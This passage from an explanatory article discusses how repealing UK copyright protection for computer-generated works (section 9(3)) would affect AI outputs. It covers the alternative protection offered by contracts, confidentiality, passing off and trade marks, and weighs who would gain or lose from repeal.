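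According to Taylor Wessing, the standard terms of most generative AI platforms say that the user owns all copyright in the outputs. These terms currently discourage the provider from claiming to be the deemed author. After repeal they would have little effect on text and pictures, because a provider cannot transfer a copyright that does not exist. They would still be useful for music and video, where the provider might otherwise claim to be the producer.

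A provider could promise more than ownership by agreeing, for example, not to reuse a customer's outputs or show them to anyone else. But it could hardly promise that no other customer would ever get a similar picture, and its promises would not bind people outside the contract.

A seller can usually enforce a contract only against the customers who agreed to it. A website selling AI-generated pictures could forbid buyers to share them and sue a buyer who posted one online, but it usually could not sue the people who then downloaded it.

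#### Confidentiality

The law of confidence protects valuable secrets, whether a person or a machine created them. It could cover the payroll company's source code, an unreleased advertising campaign or a carefully tested set of prompts. The protection has no fixed term, so it could outlast a 50-year copyright. The company could also sue an engineer who took the code to a competitor, and often the competitor too, if the competitor knew where the code had come from.

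The business has to take reasonable steps to keep the secret, such as limiting access to the code and checking what its AI provider may do with it. Confidentiality does not stop a rival from independently working out how a product functions, or from studying a copy it bought, unless a valid contract term forbids this. AI agents are making that kind of study much cheaper. Confidentiality also cannot protect posters and book covers, because people have to see them.

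#### Passing off and trade marks

Passing off protects a business from rivals who mislead its customers. The business must show that it has a reputation with the public, that the rival's conduct is likely to deceive people, and that this causes damage. In 1990 the House of Lords used passing off to stop a company from selling lemon juice in plastic lemons that looked too much like the Jif brand's.

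If Aisha's employer had used the same picture of a sleeping fox on its posters for ten years, shoppers might connect the fox with its garden centres. The company could then stop a competitor from putting the fox above its entrance. It probably could not stop a publisher from printing the fox on birthday cards, because few people would think the garden centre had made them. It could not protect a picture it generated last week in this way, because shoppers would not yet connect that picture with the company.

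The company could also register the fox as a trade mark, which does not require a human author and can last indefinitely if renewed every ten years. Registration would mainly stop others from using the fox as a brand. It would suit a logo or mascot but would be impractical for the hundreds of pictures that a marketing department generates each month.

### Who would gain and who would lose

Repeal would benefit people who want to reuse wholly AI-generated text and pictures, such as teachers who need a diagram for a worksheet. They would still risk infringing copyright, because a model can reproduce material from its training data, and repeal would not affect the copyright in that material.

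Repeal would mostly hurt people who publish wholly AI-generated work and need to stop others from copying it. They include sellers of AI-generated stock pictures and books, small developers whose apps consist mainly of agent-written code, and copyleft projects that accept such code. Large companies would lose the same legal rights, but they can more easily pay people to edit important outputs, keep code on their own servers and register trade marks.

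There is a good case that repeal would change little in practice. Howley, who opposes removing section 9(3) without a replacement, accepts in Proskauer's interview that reliance on it was already limited. The right is doubtful because of the originality problem, and businesses that sell abroad already manage without it in most countries. Most AI outputs, such as emails and internal reports, are not worth copying, and courts may find a human author for many of the rest. Solicitors Journal's *AI and copyright law face uncertain future* notes that courts have been willing to do so even for works that might count as computer-generated.

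Some people already behave as though section 9(3) did not exist. In *AI has no copyright?*, Guadamuz describes social media users who tell AI artists that they will copy their work because it has no copyright, a belief that comes largely from American cases. He suspects that many of the characters in these works are protected, because artists designed them by traditional methods and used AI only to animate them. Repeal would make the copyists right about wholly AI-generated pictures and tunes, but it might also encourage them to copy work that was still protected by copyright.

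The view that repeal would change little is most convincing for pictures and everyday text. It is less convincing for software, because AI agents are taking over more of the work that gives engineers authorship of their code. A company may rely on ordinary copyright today because its engineers still design and rewrite much of its code, but it may have much less human-authored code in a few years. Section 9(3) would then matter more to that company than you would expect from how little people have relied on it so far.
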